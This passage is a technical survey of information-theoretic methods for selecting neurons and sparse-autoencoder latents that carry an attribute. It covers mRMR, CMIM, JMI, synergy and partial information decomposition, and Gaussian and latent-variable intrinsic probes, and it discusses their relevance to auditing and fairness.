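Latents that split an attribute violate the assumption that a latent's contribution shrinks as the set grows. In the example, the tenth latent carries 0.052 bits by itself but adds 0.242 bits once the other nine are in the set. In the worst case, two features determine the attribute only through their exclusive-or, so a greedy search for a pair may find none of the one bit available.

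The bound also applies to the exact score, not to the pairwise criteria. In the table of scores for the fourth pick, all the selected features are independent given A, yet CIFE favors the coin. If features were independent given A, a pairwise criterion would be unnecessary, because the probability of any joint pattern within each class would be the product of the single-feature probabilities. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan build on this observation by replacing the pairwise form with a variational bound on the information in the whole set.

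The comparison with the best set of k features also limits what an auditor can conclude. Finding 65% of the information in the best ten latents may be enough for a monitor, but it doesn't bound how much information remains in the other 16,374, which someone trying to remove the attribute needs to know.

### The record on neurons and latents

A brief search found no study that runs mRMR, CMIM or JMI on neurons or latents to locate an attribute, although a longer one might find some. The closest use of mRMR is in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). A concept bottleneck model predicts human-named concepts, then predicts the label from them. The paper uses mRMR to rank the concepts by importance before training, so the criterion scores human annotations rather than a learned representation.

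Other studies apply information theory to trained networks but use different criteria. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) measures, for each neuron separately, the mutual information between whether the neuron is active and the token's position in the text. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) estimates conditional mutual information about a protected attribute to decide where to edit a network. It trains a classifier on the internal activations and converts the classifier's accuracy into a lower bound on information. For example, 90% accuracy on a balanced binary attribute implies at least 0.531 bits. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) avoids pairwise assumptions by estimating a lower bound on the information that a set of neurons jointly carries about a grammatical attribute.

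Recent work on SAEs mostly selects latents from a ranking. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, scores each latent separately by how well its activation distinguishes examples of the concept from other examples. *ESSI* (2026), a search method for concepts in image models, takes the smallest number of latents from the top of a ranked list, up to 64, for which a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all latents. This rule adapts the set's size to the concept, but the set will also include any near-copies of the top latents in the list.

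*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) searches for latents as a group because splitting spreads a concept over several latents. For each annotated image attribute, it greedily adds latents to a "coalition" and scores how well their combined on/off activations match the annotation. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not mutual information. Because the method scores the whole coalition, it does not need the independence assumptions behind the pairwise criteria.

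The evidence for using mRMR, CMIM or JMI on latents is therefore indirect: theory, and experiments on other kinds of data. Testing them would not require much new software, because *FEAST*, the library Brown and colleagues released, already implements common criteria of this kind. It requires discrete inputs, so one would first have to record latents as on or off or divide their activations into bins. One could then reorder the same latents with CMIM or JMI and use the stopping rule in ESSI to check whether the probe reaches 95% with fewer of them.

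## Features that are informative only together

All the greedy methods so far start with the feature that has the highest relevance, and most then compare each candidate with one selected feature at a time. This can fail when features have *synergy*, which is information about the attribute that a group carries together but no smaller part of the group carries. Three small examples show how much synergy each criterion can detect. In all three, F4 is again a coin flip unrelated to everything else and always scores 0.

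### Exclusive-or

Suppose a language model answers yes-or-no questions about a document. Latent X1 fires when the document supports "yes", and latent X2 fires when the model answers "yes". The attribute is whether the answer contradicts the document, which happens when exactly one of the two latents fires. This relation is an exclusive-or:

A = X1 ⊕ X2

If X1 and X2 are like independent fair coins, half of the answers are contradictions. Knowing only X1 leaves the probability of a contradiction at one half, so I(X1;A) = 0, and the same holds for X2. Together they determine A, so I(X1,X2;A) = 1 bit.

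At the first pick, X1 and X2 tie with the coin, and any latent with even slight relevance ranks above them. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, one of the two would therefore be selected only by luck. If X1 is selected, ranking by relevance still gives X2 a score of 0, and so does mRMR, because X2 has no relevance and no overlap with X1. JMI computes I(X2;A|X1), which is 1 bit, and selects X2. The published CMIM formula gives the same score, but Fleuret's code takes the smaller of this score and X2's relevance of 0, so it cannot distinguish X2 from the coin.

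The CMIM formula also fails if the set contains the coin as well as X1. X2 adds no information about A when only the coin is known, so its minimum score is 0. X2 also scores 0 if a useful feature such as F1 replaces the coin and its errors are unrelated to X1 and X2. JMI averages the scores, so X2 still gets 0.5 in both cases.

But the average shrinks as the set grows. Suppose the set contains X1 and four features like F3, whose errors are independent of everything else. JMI scores X2 at 0.200 and a fifth such feature at 0.202, so it picks the fifth feature. That feature would add 0.073 bits, while X2 would add 0.309 and remove all remaining uncertainty.

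Most models contradict their documents less than half the time. If 10% of answers are contradictions, regardless of which answer the document supports, X1 and X2 still carry no information about A separately, and together they carry its full entropy, 0.469 bits. But they now match on 90% of inputs, because the model usually agrees with the document, so they share 0.531 bits. mRMR counts this overlap as redundancy and gives X2 a score of −0.531, lower than the coin's.

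### A feature that cancels noise

Now let A and N be independent fair bits, with

X1 = A + N

X2 = N

For example, X1 could be a neuron whose activation rises by 1 when an answer is hallucinated and by another 1 when the topic is technical, and X2 a neuron that responds only to technical topics. When X1 is 0 or 2, it determines A. When X1 is 1, which happens on half of the inputs, A could be either value, so X1 carries 0.5 bits about A. X2 alone carries none, but subtracting it from X1 gives A exactly, so the pair carries 1 bit.

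Every criterion selects X1 first. X2 would then add 0.5 bits, and JMI and the CMIM formula both give it that score. The CMIM code gives it 0. mRMR gives it −0.5 because X1 carries half a bit of information about N, so mRMR ranks the coin above X2.

Unlike exclusive-or, this case can be solved by a linear probe, which gives X1 a positive weight and X2 an equal negative one. This raises accuracy from 75% with X1 alone to 100%. A sparse regression over all neurons can also find the pair. However, X2 has the same average in both classes, so a preliminary filter by mean difference, like the one Gurnee and colleagues used, could remove it. Recording only whether a feature fired also loses information. X1 fires whenever A or N is 1, so in on/off form the pair carries only 0.5 bits about A, of which X2 adds 0.189.

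Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, discuss a neuroscience example from Haufe and colleagues. Electrical activity from the heart contaminates a recording of the brain, so a separate recording of the heart helps to decode the brain signal. They point out that a feature's weight in such a model may reflect how it corrects another feature rather than any relation to the target. An auditor who reads probe weights could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the neuron for technical topics responds to hallucination.

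### Three-bit parity

In the last example, the attribute is the parity of three independent fair bits:

A = X1 ⊕ X2 ⊕ X3

Knowing any two of the features X1, X2 and X3 leaves A at even odds, so each feature and each pair carries 0 bits about A, while all three together carry 1 bit. Pairwise criteria cannot identify X3 as useful even when X1 and X2 are already in the set, because they compare X3 with X1 and X2 separately, and neither pair carries information about A.

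Once X1 and X2 are selected, the exact score, I(X3;A|X1,X2), is 1 bit, so a greedy search using it would add X3. But the search can select the first two of the three features only by chance, because all three tie with the coin at 0 in the first step, and X2 and X3 still score 0 after X1 is selected.

This table gives the scores for all three examples in bits:

| Example | Already selected | Candidate | Ranking | mRMR | JMI | CMIM, formula | CMIM, code | Really added |
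|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | X1 | X2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | X1 and the coin | X2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise | X1 | X2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noise | X1 and the coin | X2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parity | X1 | X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | X1 and X2 | X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Wu, Gupta and Bajaj (2016), in *Higher Order Mutual Information Approximation for Feature Selection*, use a similar example with two coins and a third feature that is always 0, where the attribute is present when the coins match. They conclude that a low-order method should select the constant feature. This overstates the problem, because all three features are tied, each with zero relevance on its own. In a finite sample, a coin's estimated relevance is usually slightly above zero by chance, while the constant's is exactly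 zero, so a ranking would tend to prefer a coin.

Testing every combination would in principle find latents that are informative only together, but 16,384 latents form about 730 billion triples, so methods that score groups need a way to test only some of them.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Relevance and conditional information each mix two kinds of information. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, separates them. It divides what two features X and Z carry about A into four parts, none of them negative:

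I(X,Z;A) = unique to X + unique to Z + redundant + synergistic

Unique information is available from only one of the features, and redundant information from either. Synergistic information requires both. The relevance of a feature is whatever it provides without the other:

I(X;A) = unique to X + redundant

I(Z;A) = unique to Z + redundant

By the chain rule, I(X;A|Z) is the total minus I(Z;A), which leaves

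I(X;A|Z) = unique to X + synergistic

Going from relevance to conditional information therefore removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic one. The difference is

I(X;A) − I(X;A|Z) = redundant − synergistic

If this difference is zero, the features may have neither redundancy nor synergy, or equal amounts of both. The difference also equals I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|A), by the identity used earlier for mRMR. mRMR subtracts only I(X;Z), which can be large even when the features share no information about A, as with the noise-cancelling pair.

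Ordinary information theory gives only three independent equations for the four parts, so at least one part needs its own definition. Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proposed a popular definition of unique information. They consider every joint distribution of X, Z and A that matches the data on the pair X and A and on the pair Z and A, while the relation between X and Z may change. The unique information of X is the smallest value of I(X;A|Z) among these distributions.

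Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, explain when this value is zero: when one could imitate X by adding random errors to Z. F3 is an example. Flipping F1 at random on 12.5% of inputs produces a feature that agrees with A 80% of the time, just as F3 does. F3 therefore has no unique information relative to F1. These are the decompositions, in bits, for pairs from this section and earlier ones:

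| Pair | Unique to first | Unique to second | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and its copy F2 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| F1 and F3 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.105 |
| Weapons latent and fraud latent | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.689 |
| A + N and N | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The definition counts the 0.105 bits that F3 adds to F1 as synergy, even though F3 is just a second noisy measurement of the same attribute, with independent errors. Finding synergy in a network is therefore not evidence of anything like exclusive-or. The definition also treats 0.311 bits from the weapons and fraud latents as redundant, even though the two never fire together, because each latent on its own has the same statistical relation to harmfulness.

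The amounts of unique, redundant and synergistic information can depend on the definition used. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the one by Bertschinger and colleagues, while *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) defines redundancy as the smaller of I(X;A) and I(Z;A). The two definitions agree on all five pairs in the table. They disagree when an attribute has four equally likely values, such as combinations of two genders and two age groups, and one latent reveals the gender while the other reveals the age group. The first definition gives each latent 1 unique bit, while the second gives the pair 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit, even though the latents share no information.

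Wollstadt and colleagues warn about measures that consider how much information features provide but not what that information is. They expect the choice of measure to make little qualitative difference to their own definition of relevance, since conditional information does not depend on how one divides it into parts. Larger groups of features are also a problem because the number of parts grows from 4 for two features to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

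### Conditional information as a criterion

Using this framework, Wollstadt and colleagues define a candidate's relevance as its unique information plus its synergy with the selected set. This sum equals I(F;A|X_S), the exact greedy score. They conclude that this score is better than plain relevance if there is enough data to estimate it, because plain relevance includes redundant information and leaves out synergy.

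The algorithm combines the exact greedy search with tests against shuffled data. It stops adding features when the best remaining one contributes no more than chance would explain. It then tests the weakest selected feature given the others, removes it if its contribution is not significant, and repeats until the weakest one passes.

They compared this with a version that selects by plain relevance, on artificial data with nine or ten features and 1,000 samples. The table shows the share of truly relevant features that each version found, averaged over 100 runs. The Friedman tests are standard regression problems in which some features interact, and the time series add some features together and multiply others.

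| Data | Conditional information | Plain relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Time series by Runge and colleagues | 99.6% | 54.7% |
| Friedman I | 100.0% | 81.0% |
| Friedman II | 50.5% | 56.8% |
| Friedman III | 3.5% | 3.3% |

Conditional information has a large advantage in two of the tests. In Friedman II it found fewer relevant features, but the two it selected predicted the target better than any other subset, so the ones it missed may not have mattered. In Friedman III almost all the information was synergistic, and both versions failed. The theory is correct about what the conditional score includes, but at the first step no features have been selected, so the score measures only each feature's relevance on its own.

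Wollstadt and colleagues placed the points of one class on a sphere and those of the other class on a larger sphere around it, and used the three coordinates as features. No coordinate had significant information about the class by itself, but each did once at least one other coordinate was available. On these data, the algorithm would usually stop before selecting any features.

They also found that adding two features together produced at least as much synergy as multiplying them. This fits the result for F1 and F3, although people usually expect synergy to require complicated interactions. It also means that a greedy search can succeed with many forms of synergy, because each feature is somewhat relevant on its own.

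### Protected attributes in combinations of features

Synergy can hide discrimination. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that shows an advertisement for a software engineering job to men with strong coding skills and to women with weak ones. If gender and skill are independent and both are evenly split, men and women see the advertisement equally often, so the decision alone carries 0 bits about gender. But every decision depends on gender, and the women suited to the job never see the advertisement. Given a person's skill level, the decision reveals gender completely, which is 1 bit.

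Dutta and colleagues call this *masked disparity*. They want to measure how much disparity remains after allowing for "critical" features, such as a coding test that an employer may legitimately use. If a critical feature and another feature reveal gender only in combination, Dutta and colleagues count that information as non-exempt, because the critical feature alone does not explain it.

Conditional information can detect the masked disparity in the advertisement, but it can also give a false positive. Suppose a critical test score equals A + N, as in the noise-cancelling example, and a model outputs N without using the score. The output does not depend on the protected attribute, but someone who knows the test score can use the output to learn more about the attribute, so the conditional information is 0.5 bits. Unique information is correctly 0 in this case, but it is also 0 for the advertisement,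 where there is discrimination.

Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure based only on observed frequencies can have all six properties they want. In the advertisement example, gender influences the company's decision. The joint frequencies of gender, skill and decision would be the same if the company decided by tossing a coin and the skill measure were the exclusive-or of gender and the result of the toss, but gender would then have no influence on the decision. Distinguishing the two cases requires a causal model.

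Hamman and Dutta apply the decomposition to standard fairness tests. *Statistical parity* requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the protected attribute A, so its gap is I(A;Ŷ), which includes unique and redundant information but no synergy. *Equalised odds* requires independence among people with the same true label Y, so its gap, I(A;Ŷ|Y), does include synergy. In their hiring example, a model approves qualified candidates from one group and unqualified candidates from the other. The gap in statistical parity is 0, while the gap in equalised odds is 1 bit. As an illustration without measurements, they also mention postal codes, whose separate digits may carry no information about race even though the whole code carries a lot.

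A different approach is to score subsets of features and then divide the credit among their members. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, use two scores for a subset X_S. The accuracy score is the conditional information that the subset provides about the label, given the protected attribute and all other features. In terms of the decomposition, this is unique plus synergistic information. The discrimination score is a product:

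D(X_S) = redundant(Y; X_S, A) × I(X_S;A) × I(X_S;A|Y)

The first factor is the information about the label Y that the subset shares with the protected attribute. The product is zero if the subset is independent of the attribute, of the label, or of the attribute given the label. A feature's final score is its Shapley value computed from D.

This can detect an exclusive-or. Suppose A = X1 ⊕ X2 and the label agrees with A 90% of the time, independently of X1 and X2 given A. Each feature alone has a discrimination score of 0, while the pair scores 0.531 × 1 × 0.469, or about 0.25. The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature.

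Khodadadian and colleagues tested their scores on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, with race as the protected attribute and arrest within two years as the label. Of five features, age and the number of prior offences had the highest discrimination scores. Removing either one from a neural network classifier reduced the racial bias of its predictions more than removing any of the other three. But the number of prior offences also had the highest accuracy score, about twice that of the next feature, so removing it also makes the predictions less accurate.

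Five features have only 32 subsets, but an exact calculation for 16,384 latents is impossible. The scores are also hard to interpret because the product has no natural unit, and the COMPAS values are only a few millionths.

### Evidence from trained networks

These examples matter for auditing only if networks store attributes in such combinations. Research on exclusive-or is relevant, but much of it concerns the opposite situation, in which a network has already combined two features into one direction. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small artificial networks, Marks observed in 2024 that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in language models. A linear probe can then read the exclusive-or from the activation vector, which it could not do reliably from the two original features alone.

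Such a direction makes the attribute easier to find. If every neuron has the same average activation with and without the attribute, the best logistic regression gives every neuron a weight of zero. So if a logistic probe gives the labels of new inputs a higher likelihood than the base rate does, at least one neuron must have some relevance by itself, though perhaps only a little. Accuracy above the base rate is weaker evidence. With two fair coins, a linear rule that checks whether at least one is heads predicts their exclusive-or correctly in three of the four combinations, although neither coin has any relevance by itself. If the neurons had pure synergy, ranking them individually would fail to find them, and a logistic probe would have no better likelihood than the base rate. When a nonlinear classifier succeeds where a logistic probe fails, the reason may be synergy, or it may be a single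 neuron whose relation to the attribute is like the one between sentiment and opinion.

It is unclear how common exclusive-or directions are. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter tried to repeat the result on another model. The two features were whether a text began with the name Alice and whether a product review was positive. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on their exclusive-or. This is not evidence for a separate exclusive-or direction, because a probe can reach 75% without one by detecting whether at least one of the features is present. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, a probe exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

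The discussion also contains a plausible explanation for weak exclusive-or directions. If a network computes two features with some of the same components, it may represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present. A probe can use these differences even if the network does not use the combination. *Compressed Computation* reports that such directions can require much larger probe weights. In its artificial network, the largest weight needed to read an original feature was 4, compared with about 13.3 for the exclusive-or. A probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to favour the original feature.

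Features that need more than one dimension provide stronger evidence for joint coding. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on a circle. A position on a circle requires two coordinates, but not all of its information is synergistic. If twelve equally likely months are spaced evenly, with January on the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate alone provides 2.75 of the 3.58 bits needed to identify the month.

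Each coordinate alone could still carry no information about some attributes of a month. If each quarter of the year fills one quadrant of the circle, and the attribute is whether a month is in either the first or third quarter, then each coordinate carries 0 bits about the attribute and the two together carry 1 bit, as in exclusive-or. But if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, a single coordinate is enough, because it is far from zero in the first and third quarters and closer to zero in the other two. The representation is the same in both cases, so the synergy depends on which coordinates one chooses as features.

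Synergy matters when choosing between neurons and latents because an SAE can remove it by turning a combination of neurons into one latent, or create it by splitting one concept among several latents, as with weapons and fraud. Finding no synergy among neurons therefore does not rule it out among latents, or vice versa.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures synergy directly in language models. It applies a time-series version of the decomposition to every pair of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and ranks the heads by how synergistic their interactions are. The most synergistic heads form a core in several model families. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarizes this evidence and states that the core is absent in networks with random weights, which suggests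 that training produces it. Disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

These results make it likely that trained networks contain synergy of some kind, but they are little evidence of how often a search for an attribute would fail. The analysis measures how the activity of a pair of heads relates to the pair's later activity, and it uses no labels for gender, hallucination or any other attribute. It also covers only pairs, so it could not detect a three-way parity. For auditing, the noise-cancelling case is probably a greater concern than parity, because networks often mix several influences in one neuron, and even a linear probe can benefit from separating them.

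## Scoring whole groups of features

Most of the criteria so far compare a candidate with one selected feature at a time, although the exact greedy score compares it with all of them at once. Estimating that score by counting joint patterns introduces an error that grows quickly with the number of selected features. Some methods avoid this counting by assuming a simple shape for the joint distribution or training a classifier, and can then score a group of 50 neurons as a whole.

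### Why counting stops at pairs

To estimate I(X;A|Z) by counting, one builds a separate table of X against A for each value of Z. Chance produces a slight relation in every table, and these errors add up because no table's estimate can be negative. If X is unrelated to A, the average estimate in a large sample is approximately

(|X| − 1)(|A| − 1)|Z| / (2N ln 2)

bits, where |X|, |A| and |Z| are the numbers of values that each variable takes and N is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and binary variables, this gives 0.0007 bits when there is no Z, and each binary feature added to Z doubles it. The next table compares the formula with the actual average for a useless candidate, assuming that all the features are independent fair coins.

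| Selected features | Joint patterns | Inputs per pattern | Formula (bits) | Actual average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 256 | 3.9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.03 |

The formula breaks down at about ten features, and for 13 it gives more bits than a binary attribute can have. The actual average falls again because a pattern that occurs in only one input contributes nothing, since X and A each have a single value there and no relation can be measured. As more features join the set, the estimate approaches zero for every candidate, useful or not. Brown and colleagues saw this on GISETTE after selecting 13 features.

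The random variation between candidates grows too. With five selected features, the best of 16,384 useless latents typically scores about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.012 when no features have been selected. Neurons divided into ten bins reach the limit sooner. A useless neuron scores 0.065 bits on average after conditioning on just one other neuron.

Lefakis and Fleuret (2014), in *Jointly Informative Feature Selection*, argue for simplifying the model of the data instead of ignoring how features behave together. The simplest such model for continuous activations is a Gaussian, which needs only a mean for each feature and a covariance for each pair.

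### One Gaussian for each value of the attribute

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell use Gaussians to build a probe that they train once and can then apply to any subset of neurons. Without such a probe, a greedy search for 50 of 768 neurons would have to train about 37,000 separate classifiers. Their procedure is:

1. For each value a of the attribute, estimate the average activation vector μₐ and the covariance matrix Σₐ from the inputs with that value. Also record the share of inputs p(a).
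2. To score a subset C, keep only the entries of μₐ that belong to C, and only those rows and columns of Σₐ. For a Gaussian this gives exactly the distribution of the smaller vector, so there is nothing to refit.
3. For each held-out input, compute the probability of each value by Bayes' rule, where h_C stands for the activations in C and N(…) for the Gaussian density:

p(a | h_C) = p(a) N(h_C; μₐ, Σₐ) / Σ p(a′) N(h_C; μₐ′, Σₐ′), summed over every value a′

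4. Average the logarithm of the probability given to the correct value. This leads to a lower bound on the information in the subset:

I(H_C;A) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ p(correct value | h_C)

The inequality holds because a classifier's misfit, the first term in Brown and colleagues' decomposition of the likelihood, is never negative. A poor model of the activations lowers the bound and cannot push it above the true value, apart from sampling error in the held-out data. An auditor can therefore state that a group of neurons carries at least a certain number of bits about the attribute.

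Adding a neuron to the set never reduces the true information, but it can lower the bound if the Gaussians describe the larger set badly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore keep adding neurons up to 50, even if the bound drops, and report the highest value reached along the way.

They studied grammatical attributes of words, such as number, tense, case and gender, in linguist-annotated text from 36 languages. They used one part of the text to fit the Gaussians, another to choose neurons and a third to measure the result. The representations came from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, and from the last layer of a multilingual version of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that represents each token with 768 numbers. Both are much older than the models in most of the SAE research described earlier.

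On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to capture most of the information the probe could find, compared with about 10 for fastText. With two neurons, the bound for fastText was 30.6% of the attribute's entropy, around twice the figure for BERT. With 50 neurons, the gap narrowed to about 5 percentage points. For English verbs, two BERT neurons largely separate the present tense from the past.

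The study also gives a reason to measure information in bits rather than accuracy. For Latin, the probe's accuracy averaged slightly more than 65% across attributes, but always guessing the most common value was equally accurate, and the bound on information was about zero.

### Exclusive-or with Gaussians

Because each value of the attribute has its own covariance matrix, the probe can represent an exclusive-or. Suppose each of two neurons has an activation near +1 or −1, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the attribute is present when their signs differ. Both neurons average zero whether or not the attribute is present. However, their correlation is −0.8 when it is present and +0.8 when it is absent. In the probe's formula, the averages and variances cancel, leaving

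ln [ p(absent | x₁, x₂) / p(present | x₁, x₂) ] = 3.56 × x₁x₂

The probe therefore looks at the sign of the product, which is the right rule, and is correct on about 96% of inputs.

A greedy search can still miss the pair, as in the earlier exclusive-or example, because each neuron alone has the same Gaussian in both classes and so scores zero. Once the set includes one of the two, the Gaussian probe has an advantage over JMI and CMIM because other features in the set do not dilute the second neuron's score.

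The search could instead start from the best pair. BERT's 768 neurons form 294,528 pairs, and scoring each one requires only two small covariance matrices that are already available. This search would still miss a three-bit parity. Within each class, every pair of the three features is uncorrelated, so the averages and covariances are the same whether or not the attribute is present. A Gaussian probe can describe only pairwise dependence, so it scores even the complete group of three at zero bits.

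### Training one probe on random subsets

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, removed the Gaussian assumption. They train a single classifier, usually a linear one, on constantly changing random subsets of neurons, so that it learns weights that work reasonably well for any subset. (The latent variable in the title is the unobserved choice of subset, and it has nothing to do with SAE latents.)

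Formally, the probability of a value of the attribute is an average over all subsets C:

p(a | h) = Σ p(C) p(a | h_C)

With 768 neurons there are 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, so nobody can compute the sum. Instead, training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm,

log p(a | h) ≥ E_q[ log p(a, C | h) ] + H(q)

where q is a distribution from which one can draw subsets and H(q) is its entropy. Each training step draws five subsets, sets all the other neurons to zero, and adjusts both the classifier and q. In one version, called Poisson sampling, every neuron has its own probability of being in the subset. In conditional Poisson sampling, one first draws the size of the subset, with all sizes equally likely, and then its members. This gives the classifier much more practice with small subsets.

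Stańczak and colleagues tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute, again with multilingual BERT. They drew 100 random subsets of neurons of each size and measured the bound as a share of the attribute's entropy. The linear probe in the table was trained on all neurons at once.

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
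| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

A negative value means that the probe predicted worse than a baseline that uses only how common each attribute value is. This happens when a probe is very confident and wrong, because the loss in bits has no upper limit. A few very bad cases dominate the Gaussian averages, whose standard deviations are more than twice as large as the averages. In a direct comparison, conditional Poisson had the better bound in only 58% of cases with 50 neurons, but in 99% with 250.

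The Gaussian probe also predicts well despite its bad bounds. With 50 neurons, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 73% for conditional Poisson. Its main problem is therefore overconfidence, which may come partly from how it estimates covariances. BERT has far more pairs of neurons than there are labelled words for many grammatical values, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues stabilise the estimates with a Bayesian prior. With the settings they list, the prior multiplies the measured covariances by roughly N / (N + 1,540), where N is the number of training words with that value. For 1,000 words, the variances shrink to about 40% of their measured size, which makes the log-odds about 2.5 times too large. This barely changes which value the probe ranks as most likely, but it greatly exaggerates that value's probability.

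These results also weaken the finding that 35 neurons are enough. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues observed little gain in accuracy from using the full vector instead of 50 selected neurons. But in the later study, the Gaussian probe reached 87% accuracy with all 768 neurons, while the linear probe reached 95%. The Gaussian probe could not make good use of large sets, so its accuracy would level off even if the remaining neurons contained more information.

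A shared probe also recovers less information than a classifier trained for each subset. Stańczak and colleagues trained such classifiers for six attributes as a comparison. With 50 random neurons, the retrained classifiers recovered 0.36 of the entropy and the conditional Poisson probe recovered 0.21, so sharing one set of weights lost about 40% of the measurable information. With 500 neurons, the figures were 0.79 and 0.77. Replacing the Poisson probe's linear classifier with a small neural network raised its figure for 50 neurons from 0.21 to 0.26. Selecting neurons for grammatical number in English took hours with retraining and minutes or less with Poisson sampling.

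When the researchers used the probes to select neurons greedily, the Gaussian probe gave slightly higher bounds than the conditional Poisson probe for small sets and much lower bounds for large ones. A Gaussian probe is therefore a reasonable choice for a search that stops after about ten neurons, especially if a new classifier is then trained on the selected neurons to measure their information.

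### Grammatical gender

For grammatical gender, the bound was higher for Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders in these data, than for Russian and Polish, which have three. It also rose more slowly for Russian and Polish as neurons were added, so the information seems to be spread over more neurons in those languages. Stańczak and colleagues attribute the lower values to three genders being harder to tell apart than two. But the comparison covers only four languages, and both three-gender languages are Slavic, so other differences between the languages could also explain the lower values.

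The researchers also compared the 30 most informative neurons for each language and found significant overlap for gender, number and case. Two random sets of 30 neurons, each drawn from 768, would share 1.2 on average. Multilingual BERT therefore appears to reuse some neurons across languages, but this overlap does not prove that a probe trained on one language would work on another.

Grammatical gender is a class of nouns, and for most nouns it has nothing to do with people. For example, the Portuguese word for "table" is feminine. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, separates this linguistic sense from gender as a person's identity and as social expectations. Neurons that predict grammatical gender could be useless for predicting whether a text describes a man or a woman. Grammatical gender does match the person's gender in words such as the Portuguese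 "professora", a female teacher, so a search with grammatical labels might find some relevant neurons, but a search for the protected attribute still needs labels that describe people.

### A score from leftover variance

Intrinsic probing uses a classifier to bound information. Lefakis and Fleuret also assume a Gaussian for each class, but they compute the information directly, as the entropy of the features minus their average entropy within a class. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix. But the overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, whose entropy has no simple formula.

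They replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same average and covariance. No distribution with that covariance has higher entropy, so this gives an upper bound on the information. The bound grows without limit as the classes move apart, so they cap it at the attribute's entropy, which is the most information the features can carry about the attribute. They call this the Gaussian compromise. For a neuron with a standard deviation of 1 within each of two balanced classes, the bound is 0.5 bits when the class averages differ by 2, and the true value is 0.49. When the averages differ by 4, the cap applies and the bound is 1 bit, compared with a true value of about 0.91.

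Before the cap applies, the gain from adding a feature F to the selected set S is

score(F) = ½ log₂ var(F|S) − ½ Σ p(a) log₂ var(F|S,a)

where var(F|S) is the variance of F that remains after the best linear prediction from the selected features, and var(F|S,a) is the same quantity within one class. A copy of a selected feature has no variance left in either case, so one must exclude it or treat its score as zero. A feature scores well if the selected features predict it much better within each class than across the whole dataset.

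For the two correlated neurons from the section on redundancy, the stronger neuron leaves 0.27 of the weaker one's variance unexplained overall, but only 0.19 within a class. The weaker neuron therefore scores ½ log₂(0.27/0.19), or 0.25 bits. Its true gain is 0.21 bits, and mRMR scored it at −0.99. The criterion also gives the noisy exclusive-or pair 0.74 bits, although each neuron alone still scores zero.

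Lefakis and Fleuret store intermediate results for each candidate, so the cost of scoring it grows only in proportion to the number of selected features. In their tests on three image datasets, selecting 100 features took between 13 and 45 times less computing time than with mRMR. These are the accuracies of a linear support vector machine with 100 features:

| Dataset | Relevance ranking | mRMR | Sparse logistic regression | Gaussian compromise |
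|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (pedestrians) | 94.68% | 86.72% | 88.64% | 96.45% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 47.37% | 43.63% | 56.81% | 55.07% |
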